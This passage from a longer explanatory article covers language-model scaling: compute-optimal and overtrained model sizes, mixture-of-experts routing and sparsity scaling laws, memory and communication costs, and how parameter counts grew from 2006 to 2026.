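Overall test scores were also hard to predict. A group of 73 experienced forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that figure more than a year early. Some behaviour barely differed between Gopher and Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues used software to rate the toxicity of 25,000 unprompted samples from each model, and the average scores were 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla.

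The scaling laws also don't describe a model's internal organisation. Kaplan and colleagues compared two networks of different shape whose losses were within 3% of each other. At four neurons per unit of width in each layer, the 6-layer network has about 103,000 feed-forward neurons and the 48-layer network has about 307,000. Inspecting every neuron by hand would take about three times as much work for the deeper network, although a scaling law predicts nearly the same loss for both.

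## Why developers depart from the compute-optimal size

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is based only on training compute. Developers also have to run the model for its users, fit it into the memory of their chips, and move data between those chips. These constraints explain why some models are much smaller than the compute-optimal size, and why others store far more parameters than they use for any one token.

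### The cost of serving users

A model uses compute every time it answers someone. Reading or writing a token takes only a forward pass, which is about two operations per parameter, compared with six in training. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the two costs together:

lifetime compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

Sardana and colleagues looked for the lowest lifetime compute at a fixed loss, rather than the lowest loss at a fixed compute budget. Lifetime compute includes both training a model with N parameters on D tokens and serving S tokens, where S counts everything the model reads and writes for its users. A smaller model needs less compute for every served token, so training it on extra text until it is as good as a larger one, which is called overtraining, can reduce lifetime compute.

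Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 above the irreducible loss, according to the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted. Halving its 70 billion parameters raises the size term from 0.081 to 0.104. To reach the same loss, the smaller model has to train on about 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, which lowers the data term from 0.075 to 0.053.

The smaller model needs 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP to train instead of 5.9 × 10²³, or 30% more. It then saves 2 × 35 billion = 70 billion operations on each served token, so the savings equal the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion served tokens. At ten billion tokens a day, that would take a little over eight months.

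The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. All four models have the same predicted loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Served tokens to break even with 70 billion parameters | Served tokens at which this size is the cheapest of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | – | 0.1 trillion |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 6.2 × 10²³ | 0.9 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
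| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 2.5 trillion | 9.4 trillion |
| 20 billion | 16.2 trillion | 811 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 13.6 trillion | 141 trillion |

The last column follows from a small change to the Chinchilla condition. Adding 1% to the parameters raises the whole lifetime compute by 1%, while adding 1% to the training tokens raises only the training part. At the cheapest size, the benefits of the two changes must be in the same proportion as their costs:

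αA/N^α = (1 + S/(3D)) × βB/D^β

With no served tokens, this is the condition for the compute-optimal size. The correction is small when S is well below 3D, so a model that few people use should stay close to the rule of 20.

Sardana and colleagues solved the problem numerically, using the uncorrected 2022 constants. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion served tokens. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text would cut lifetime compute by 28%. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 100 billion served tokens, the best alternative is only slightly different, with 6 billion parameters and 1.18 times as much text.

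The method requires the developer to forecast demand before training. It also assumes that two models of equal quality attract the same number of requests, although a smaller model may attract more because it responds faster.

### How far overtraining can go

Under the Chinchilla formula, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla's loss even with unlimited text, because the size term alone would be too large. Near this limit, the extra training needed rises steeply, as the 20-billion row shows.

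Sardana and colleagues tested high ratios directly by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, without repeating any text. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on at most 1,000. Loss kept falling up to the highest ratios tested, and so did errors on a collection of tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

However, when the researchers fitted the formula only to runs with ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters, it overestimated the benefit of additional tokens at extreme ratios. Most of the Chinchilla runs had fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, so the 35-billion-parameter example is at the edge of the tested range and the 20-billion one is far outside it. Both models would probably need more training text than the table gives and take longer to save compute overall.

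Meta's Llama models show how quickly practice changed. Llama 2 70B was trained on 29 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 70B on 214, or 15 trillion tokens in total. By the refitted formula, a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens would have had the same loss as Llama 3 70B for 58% of the training compute. But Llama 3 70B uses less compute for each token it serves, so it makes up the difference after serving about 12.5 trillion tokens.

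### How a mixture-of-experts model routes a token

Overtraining reduces the cost of serving by making the whole model smaller. A mixture-of-experts design reduces it by using only part of a large model for each token. The details differ between models, but a typical layer works like this:

1. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by a matrix with one row per expert, which gives one score for each expert. A fixed function squeezes the scores into the range from 0 to 1.
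2. The router adds a correction to each score and picks the K experts with the highest corrected scores.
3. It takes the original scores of those K experts and divides each by their sum, so that the resulting weights add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.
5. One or more shared experts, which process every token, add their own outputs.

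Suppose there are four experts with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the router picks two. If the second expert has been overused and has a correction of −0.2, its score drops to 0.4, so the router picks the first and third instead. Their weights are 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 and 0.5/1.3 = 0.38.

The corrections spread tokens evenly across the experts. After every training step, software counts the tokens each expert received and raises the correction for those that received too few. If a few experts received most of the tokens, the others would learn little and their parameters would be wasted.

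*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared experts learn what all inputs have in common, which each routed expert would otherwise have to learn separately. It also proves, for a very simplified model, that choosing only K experts per input does not limit what the model can represent, provided there are enough experts to choose from.

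Routing can also make training unstable. DeepSeek had sudden jumps in loss while training its V4 models, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. Choosing the experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters helped. This slows training by about 20%, so their software switches it on only temporarily after a jump.

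### Scaling laws for sparsity

Sparsity is the share of a model that stays inactive for each token. Some researchers define it by counting experts and others by counting parameters, but both groups ask how sparse a model should be at a fixed training budget.

For *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained models at many combinations of size and sparsity. Sparser models always had lower loss for the same amount of compute. As sparsity rose, the best total parameter count increased and the best active parameter count fell. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so the model can train on more text with the same compute. The larger total gives the model more capacity to learn from that text.

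The developer Moonshot found the same pattern when it designed Kimi K2. According to Guo (2025), its researchers kept eight active experts and one shared expert in every test model and varied only the total number of experts. Loss fell as the total rose. An online summary titled *Kimi K2* reports that a model with 48 times as many experts as it uses needs 1.69 times less compute to reach the same loss as one with 8 times as many. The sparser model has to store six times as many experts, so the saving in compute is considerably smaller than the increase in memory.

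Adding experts also shifts the compute-optimal balance toward fewer active parameters and more text. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025) fitted a formula to more than 280 runs in which each token went to a single expert. By this formula, the best dense model for a budget of 10²² FLOP has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens. The number of tokens per active parameter rises from about 5 to 11. Both ratios are well below 20, so the increase is more informative than the values.

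The advantage of sparsity depends on having enough memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts (one expert means a dense model) for three common set-ups: a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes, and a server with eight H100s.

| Training compute (FLOP) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
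| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

As the budget grows, the best number of active parameters grows too, until there is no memory left for inactive ones. Abnar and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. They fixed the total parameter count and found that the best sparsity was intermediate and fell as compute increased.

A mixture-of-experts model can still be the better choice at equal memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained three models with the same compute, each with 1.1 billion total parameters. The models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense model and used 36% and 61% less compute per token, respectively. Because they had fewer active parameters, they could be trained on more text with the same compute.

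In August 2026, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, extended these laws at Amazon to models with up to 79 billion total parameters. Their formula builds on the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/T^α + B/D^β + C/p^λ + J/(p^δ × T^γ × G^η)

T is the total parameter count, p is the share of parameters that are active, and G measures how finely the design divides its experts. With G = 4, each expert is a quarter as wide as the feed-forward block it replaces. The last two terms grow as p shrinks, so a sparser model performs worse if total size and the amount of text stay the same. At a fixed compute budget, however, a smaller p allows a larger T and D, which improves performance enough that, within the tested range, the formula always predicts the sparsest possible model will be best.

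Narrower experts reduce the penalty for sparsity. The formula predicts that dividing them further always helps, but in the actual runs the benefit levelled off between G = 4 and G = 8.

### The designs of Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4

Developers of large open models have followed these results and used more experts and made each one smaller. The table draws on *MoRE* (2026), which compares recent designs, and on developers' own reports, including the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

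| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 39 billion | 28% | 8 | 2 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 256 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% | 384 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 256 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 384 | 6 |
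| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 896 | 16 |

A developer can add capacity without adding compute per token. A.X K2 has 256 experts per layer, up from 192 in its predecessor, but the same 33 billion active parameters. Its developers chose 256 partly because a power of two divides evenly among chips.

Kimi K3's experts are smaller than its width would suggest. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the layer compresses each token's list from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 and passes the shorter list to the 16 chosen experts. Each expert then needs 33 million parameters instead of 66 million, so the same memory holds twice as many experts. The 896 experts in one layer still add up to 29.6 billion parameters. Two shared experts work on the full list. According to the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), this design and changes to attention, training and data together make K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient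 as K2. The abstract does not give the share of the gain that comes from sparsity.

In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each expert has three 7,168 × 3,072 matrices, totaling 66 million parameters. The model has 384 routed experts in each of its 61 layers, and together they hold 1.55 trillion parameters, or 97% of the model. Each token uses six of these experts and one shared expert per layer, or about 28 billion parameters across all layers. Attention and the remaining parts account for most of the other 21 billion active parameters.

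V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or 673 per active parameter, which looks like extreme overtraining, but only 21 per total parameter, which looks almost exactly compute-optimal. The smaller V4-Flash was trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 2,460 per active parameter and 113 per total parameter. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens for K2, or 484 per active parameter and 15 per total parameter.

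The rule of 20 comes from dense models, so neither ratio can be compared with it directly. A better comparison is with a dense model trained using the same compute. Training V4-Pro took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the rule of 20, that compute would train a dense model with 284 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. V4-Pro stores 5.6 times as many parameters as that model, uses about a sixth as many for each token, and trained on nearly six times as many tokens.

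The difference between total and active size also applies to the parts a researcher might examine. V4-Pro has about 72 million feed-forward neurons, 15 times as many as GPT-3, but each token passes through only 1.3 million of them, fewer than in GPT-3.

### The price in memory and communication

A server has to keep all the experts in memory, since the next token may need any of them. Developers therefore store the weights at low precision. Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but its developer trained it to work with 4-bit weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes. That is still more than twice the memory of a server with eight H100s. DeepSeek also stores V4's routed experts in 4 bits, but V4-Pro still needs roughly 0.8 terabytes.

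A model of this size is spread over many chips, so at every expert layer each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts and receives the results. According to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022), many routing methods need two exchanges between chips in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass.

According to DeepSeek's figures, V4-Pro sends each of a token's 7,168 numbers to an expert as one byte and gets it back as two, for a total of 21.5 kilobytes. Each token goes to six experts in each of 61 layers, which works out to up to 7.9 megabytes of traffic per token. For each 21.5-kilobyte exchange, the expert performs 132 million operations, or 6,144 per byte. If the connections between chips are fast enough relative to the chips' arithmetic, the chips can send one group of tokens while calculating with another, and the communication adds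 no extra time.

The number of operations per byte is twice the width of the expert, so halving the width also halves the time available to hide the communication. This limits how finely a developer can divide the experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that with very many experts, each one also receives too few tokens at a time. If a server processes 256 tokens together, each of V4-Pro's 384 routed experts receives four on average. The chip has to read all of an expert's weights from memory to process those four tokens, so it spends much of its time waiting for data.

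Sarkar and colleagues measured how much these effects matter. When they counted only operations, their law gave 1.5% active parameters as the best choice for a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. They then calculated that four servers with Nvidia B200 chips could not finish the planned training in five days if less than 4% of the parameters were active, because very sparse models used the chips so inefficiently. When they took real speeds into account, the best model was no longer the sparsest one, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest model's. Test runs with up to 250 billion total parameters confirmed the predicted ranking. The best sparsity therefore depends on the hardware, and a developer with faster connections can train a sparser model efficiently.

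### Distillation, synthetic data and reasoning at run time

In December 2024, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that the leading models had shrunk about tenfold since GPT-4. He named five causes. One was the cost of serving users, after demand for AI products jumped in 2023. Another was the correction of the 2020 scaling law, and the other three were newer techniques.

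**Distillation** trains a small model to imitate a large one. In the simplest version, the large model writes text and the small one trains on it. The developer can also train the small model to match the probabilities that the large one assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than a single correct answer. Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, had probably been distilled from larger models, but neither developer had confirmed it. For V4, DeepSeek instead used distillation to combine separate specialists, which it had trained in areas such as mathematics and coding, into one model.

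**Synthetic data** is training text that a model has generated. A developer can spend a lot of compute on producing each token, so total compute can grow while the model size and the number of training tokens stay the same. Synthetic data can also help a model remember more facts. In tests for Kimi K2, training on text that a model had rephrased in ten different ways gave 28.9% accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 23.8% from repeating the original text.

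**Reasoning at run time** means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In Erdil's example, the model generates ten reasoning tokens for every token the user sees, which multiplies the output part of S in the lifetime formula by 11. If a developer wants Chinchilla's loss and expects to serve one trillion tokens, nearly all of them output, the formula's optimal size is about 58 billion parameters without reasoning. Including the reasoning tokens raises S to about 11 trillion and lowers the optimal size to about 34 billion. Speed also matters more, because the user has to wait for the reasoning to finish.

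Reasoning may also compensate for a weakness of sparse models. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss, possibly because they do less computation per token. On language understanding and world knowledge, performance depended only on the loss. Writing out their reasoning helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters.

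### What pushes sizes up again

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking. The correction to the scaling law could happen only once, and he thought demand would grow more slowly than it had just after GPT-4. He also expected larger models to make better use of long reasoning, because small ones may lose coherence or miss complex patterns. He gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow by less than a factor of ten over the following three years.

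Better hardware is part of the reason. A mixture-of-experts model runs efficiently only if fast connections link all the chips that hold it. Servers used to join eight chips this way, but newer systems join dozens. Kimi (2026) recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips. Even with only 80 gigabytes of memory each, 64 chips would hold 5.1 terabytes, enough for K3's weights and a lot of stored conversation.

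The stored conversation and the weights share the server's limited memory. In a standard transformer, the server keeps a record of every earlier token in each layer, and the model compares each new token with all of them. DeepSeek-V4 uses two kinds of compressed record in alternating layers. In one kind, every four tokens are merged into a single entry, and V4-Pro uses only the 1,024 most relevant entries. In the other, every 128 tokens are merged, and the model uses all the entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the memory for these records that its predecessor V3.2 needs, although V4-Pro has more active parameters.

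Kimi K3 saves memory in a different way. Three out of four attention layers keep a fixed-size summary and update it with each token, instead of storing every token separately, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains. Both designs leave more memory and compute for parameters.

Larger models also remember more facts. DeepSeek tested its models before the final stages of training, under identical conditions:

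| Test (score in %) | V3.2 (671 billion total, 37 billion active) | V4-Flash (284 billion total, 13 billion active) | V4-Pro (1.6 trillion total, 49 billion active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| FACTS Parametric, facts from memory | 27.1 | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 83.3 | 82.8 | 85.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.5 |
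| GSM8K, school mathematics | 91.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |

V4-Flash and V4-Pro trained on almost the same amount of text. They are nearly equal in reasoning and school mathematics, but V4-Pro scores 25 to 29 percentage points higher on the two hardest tests of factual knowledge. DeepSeek found a similar pattern in the finished models. With more time to reason, V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks, which a model can work through step by step, but not on knowledge tasks, which depend on facts the model has stored.

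The comparison does not prove that total parameters alone determine knowledge, because V4-Pro also has almost four times as many active parameters as V4-Flash. Nor do models with more parameters always know more. V3.2 has more than twice as many total parameters as V4-Flash and nearly three times as many active ones, yet it scores lower on both of the hardest factual tests. DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's advantage to better data, architecture and training.

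## How parameter counts grew, 2006 to 2026

Between 2006 and 2026, prominent neural networks grew from fewer than 2 million parameters to 2.8 trillion. Their size doubled about once a year on average, but growth was fastest between 2018 and 2020, when OpenAI's GPT models became 1,500 times larger. Since early 2021, the largest disclosed parameter counts have risen much more slowly, and several leading models of 2024 were smaller than the ones they replaced.

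The table lists the models that mark these changes. For dense models, the two counts are equal.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto digit recogniser | 2006 | 1.7 million | 1.7 million | Calculated from layer sizes |
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 60 million | 60 million | Disclosed |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | 117 million | Disclosed |
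| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | 1.6 billion | Total disclosed, active calculated |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Unknown | Estimated |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 200 billion | Unknown | Estimated |
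| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Disclosed |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | Disclosed |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3 trillion | Unknown | Implied by a remark of Elon Musk |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Disclosed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Disclosed |
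| Qwen3.8 Max | July 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Total disclosed, active as reported |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | Disclosed |

### From digit recognition to GPT-3

In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and their success helped revive interest in networks with many layers. The network had 784 input pixels, three hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons, and ten units for the possible answers, with about 1.7 million weights connecting them. By 2009, researchers at Stanford University were using graphics chips to train a network with 100 million parameters in about a day.

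AlexNet, another Toronto network, won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 with 60 million parameters. Google had described a network with a billion parameters a few months earlier, but AlexNet was far more influential. Image networks then improved without growing steadily. Google's GoogLeNet won the same contest in 2014 with about a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters. Most of AlexNet's weights were in its last three layers, where each neuron has a separate weight for every neuron in the previous layer. Later designs relied more on convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

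Language models grew much faster once developers adopted the transformer. GPT-1 had 12 layers and a width of 768. GPT-3 had eight times the layers and sixteen times the width, so the number of parameters in its layers grew by a factor of 8 × 16² = 2,048. The whole model grew by a factor of about 1,500 in less than two years, or about fortyfold a year. It grew less than its layers did because the embedding table, which grows only in proportion to width, made up about a quarter of GPT-1.

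### The first sparse models with a trillion parameters

GPT-3 was the largest neural network for only about a month. Google's translation model GShard appeared in mid-2020, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* lists it at more than 600 billion parameters.

In January 2021 Google published the Switch Transformer, the first well-known model with more than a trillion parameters. Its largest version has 2,048 experts in each layer and sends each token to one of them. It has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, but its published dimensions imply that it uses only about 1.6 billion of them for each token, less than 1% of the number GPT-3 uses.

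Reaching such totals took little computing power. In October 2021, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba described M6-10T, an experimental model with 10 trillion parameters that they had trained in ten days on 512 graphics chips. They built it to demonstrate training methods, and no developer has since disclosed a finished language model of that size.

Dense models also kept growing for a while. Google's PaLM reached 540 billion parameters in April 2022, and no later model in the table has a disclosed active parameter count that high.

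### The 2022 study of 238 models

In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) collected the parameter counts of 238 notable models from the 1950s to 2022. They included only the largest model from each publication and fitted lines to the logarithm of parameter count over time.

| Period | Models | Approximate growth per year | Doubling time |
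|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 1.2 times | 39 months |
| 2018 to 2022, all models | 129 | 7 times | 4.2 months |
| 2018 to 2022, up to 20 billion parameters | 102 | 3 times | 8 months |
| 2018 to 2022, from 70 billion parameters | 27 | No clear trend | – |

Parameter counts grew at about the same rate in every field before 2018. Growth sped up in the middle of that year, mostly because of language models. These had grown by seven orders of magnitude between 1950 and 2018, and they grew by another five in the next four years. Vision models grew by seven orders of magnitude from 1950 to 2022.

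Sevenfold annual growth is a poor summary of the period after 2018. The fitted line explains only 31% of the variation in model size. Villalobos and colleagues thought two trends might describe the data better, with smaller models growing about threefold a year and a group of very large ones not growing at all. They also noted that early sparse models such as GShard and Switch distort the comparison. The single trend did not last. Sevenfold annual growth would have made models more than 2,000 times larger between 2022 and 2026, but the largest model in the study had about 2 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

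Hardly any models had between 20 and 70 billion parameters, which left a gap between the two groups. To test whether the gap could be a coincidence, the researchers generated 10,000 artificial datasets with steady growth and random variation. They estimated the probability of a gap that wide at around 1 in 100,000. For language models alone, the probability was 1 in 50, which is much weaker evidence against coincidence.

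The researchers favoured two explanations. The first was the extra work of splitting a model between servers. A single server with 8 or 16 graphics chips could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Anything larger had to run on several servers, joined by slower connections, and the developer had to rewrite much of the training software. Once a team had done that work, it made sense to build a model much larger than 20 billion parameters. However, the practitioners whom the researchers consulted had not named this as a major factor. The second explanation was competition. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model in the dataset, and developers who wanted to beat it mostly tried even larger models.

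Villalobos and colleagues expected the gap to close within a couple of years, and it did. Meta released a Llama model with 65 billion parameters in February 2023, and Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion in total, followed that December.

### GPT-4 and the smaller models after it

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size when it released the model in March 2023. Erdil estimates that it has 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. He calculated that the largest models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024 if growth had continued at that pace.

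Instead, the leading models became smaller. Erdil estimated from prices and response speeds that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two, and guessed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion. The published sizes of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are firmer evidence. The two best in December 2024 were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both were dense, and both did better than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of tests. The decline was therefore real even if the closed-model estimates are off by a factor of two. Its main causes were the cost of serving users and better use of training data.

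Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that reported parameter counts had stayed near one trillion for three years, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer published them for several of their largest systems. Models of undisclosed size may therefore have grown while the reported counts stayed flat.

### The return to larger models

The recovery is easiest to follow in open-weight models, nearly all of which are sparse. DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters in December 2024, and Kimi K2 passed one trillion in July 2025. Alibaba's closed Qwen-3-Max-Preview followed that September, and DeepSeek launched V4 in late April 2026. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) describes Chinese developers generally moving away from the smaller models popular in 2023 and 2024.

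In early July 2026, the largest Chinese open-weight models were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters each, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0 was already larger, with 2.4 trillion. Kimi K3 then raised the open-weight record to 2.8 trillion. A few days later, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion, according to TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). Qwen3.8 Max uses about 95 billion of its parameters for each token, according to TecnoAndroid.

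Anyone can check the size of an open-weight model. The model card for Kimi's K3 lists 93 layers, one of them dense. The experts in each of the other 92 layers hold 29.6 billion parameters, or 2.72 trillion altogether, which is 97% of the stated total. K3 is 58 times larger than an earlier model from the same developer, which has 48 billion parameters, but *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examined K3's published configuration and found that the two models arrange their attention layers in the same way.

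The French developer Mistral has followed the same path more slowly. After the dense Large 2, it built Large 3, with 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters, and then Large 4, with one trillion total and 49 billion active, as DonanımHaber reports. Between Large 2 and Large 4, a little over two years apart, the total grew eightfold while the active count fell by 60%.

Newer models are not always larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November 2026, still has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. DeepSeek's September model uses fewer active parameters than V4-Pro but comes close to it in world knowledge. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists 8 billion and 16 billion active parameters for the newer model, while V4-Pro has 49 billion.

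### Models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters

Two developers have said they are building or planning much larger models. One is Elon Musk's company, which develops the Grok models. Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he said the company was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), which recounts these statements, notes that Grok 5 was due in early 2026 and had still not appeared by 7 December.

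Musk's figures suggest that the main Grok model halved in size before growing again. If Grok 5 is twice the size of Grok 4, then Grok 4 has about 3 trillion parameters, but IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) quotes him as giving 1.5 trillion for the later Grok 4.5 and 2 trillion for Grok 4.6. Outsiders cannot check these figures because the models' weights are unpublished.

Alibaba's plans are less advanced. In September 2026, Alibaba (2026) announced that Qwen 4 was in training, without giving its size, and that the later Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 would reach 5 to 10 trillion parameters. According to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*, chief executive Eddie Wu said the company's servers could already run models above 2 trillion parameters, which he thought only "a handful of companies globally" could do. The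 Chinese developer MiniMax was also working on a 2.7-trillion-parameter model, NDTV reported in July.

A model of this size may already be in use. The analyst firm TechInsights (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters but does not explain the estimate in its summary, and Anthropic has not published a figure. Kimi K3 therefore remains the largest recent model whose size is certain.

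### How the growth rate changes with the starting point and the count

A single growth rate for these two decades can be misleading. The next table gives the average yearly factor by which the parameter count changed from each of four earlier models to Kimi K3. A factor below 1 means the count fell.

| Starting model | Total parameters, factor per year | Active parameters, factor per year |
|---|---|---|
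| AlexNet (2012) | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1.6 | 0.92 |
| Switch Transformer (2021) | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 2.7 | 0.50 |

The measured growth rate depends heavily on the starting model, even between GPT-3 and the Switch Transformer, which appeared less than eight months apart. From GPT-3, total parameters grew by about 60% a year, while active parameters fell by 8% a year, from 175 billion to 104 billion. From Switch, total parameters grew by only 11% a year, while active parameters more than doubled every year because they started so low. From Alibaba's experimental M6-10T, the total would have fallen by about a quarter each year.

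This explains a surprising figure from the market research firm Omdia. Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* reports Omdia's finding that the parameter counts of frontier models had grown more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021, but only about 5% a year since. The article does not name the models behind the calculation, but arithmetic narrows the possibilities.

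If Omdia had started from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, growth of 5% a year would have led to only about 226 billion by spring 2026, less than a quarter of Kimi K2's total. Omdia more likely started from a sparse model with over a trillion parameters. Starting from the Switch Transformer's 1.6 trillion, the same rate leads to about 2 trillion, which is between the sizes of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and ERNIE 5.0. Growth from the Switch Transformer would be less than 1% a year to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 9% a year to ERNIE 5.0. Omdia's low figure is therefore plausible for total parameters if the count begins just after the jump of 2020 and 2021. The figure also predates the largest recent models. Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported it on 27 April, almost three months before Kimi K3.

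Omdia linked the slowdown to agents, which use outside tools for some of the work that a larger model might otherwise do. But it found that small models were growing, with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters increasingly replacing those with about 100 million, making them roughly 70 to 140 times as large.

All the rates in the table are far below the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI estimates.

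The number of feed-forward neurons grew faster than the number of parameters between GPT-3 and Kimi K3. GPT-3 had 4.7 million of these neurons. K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers, and each expert has 3,072 neurons, for a total of about 253 million. The number of neurons therefore grew by a factor of 54, or 1.9 a year, while the total number of parameters grew by a factor of 16. K3's neurons have fewer weights each because its experts work on compressed lists. A researcher who wants to examine every neuron has far more to cover in K3 than in GPT-3. But a single token passes through only 16 experts in each layer, which together have about 4.5 million neurons, so a researcher who follows one token through the feed-forward layers has almost the same number to examine as in GPT-3.

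### Erdil's forecasts of December 2024

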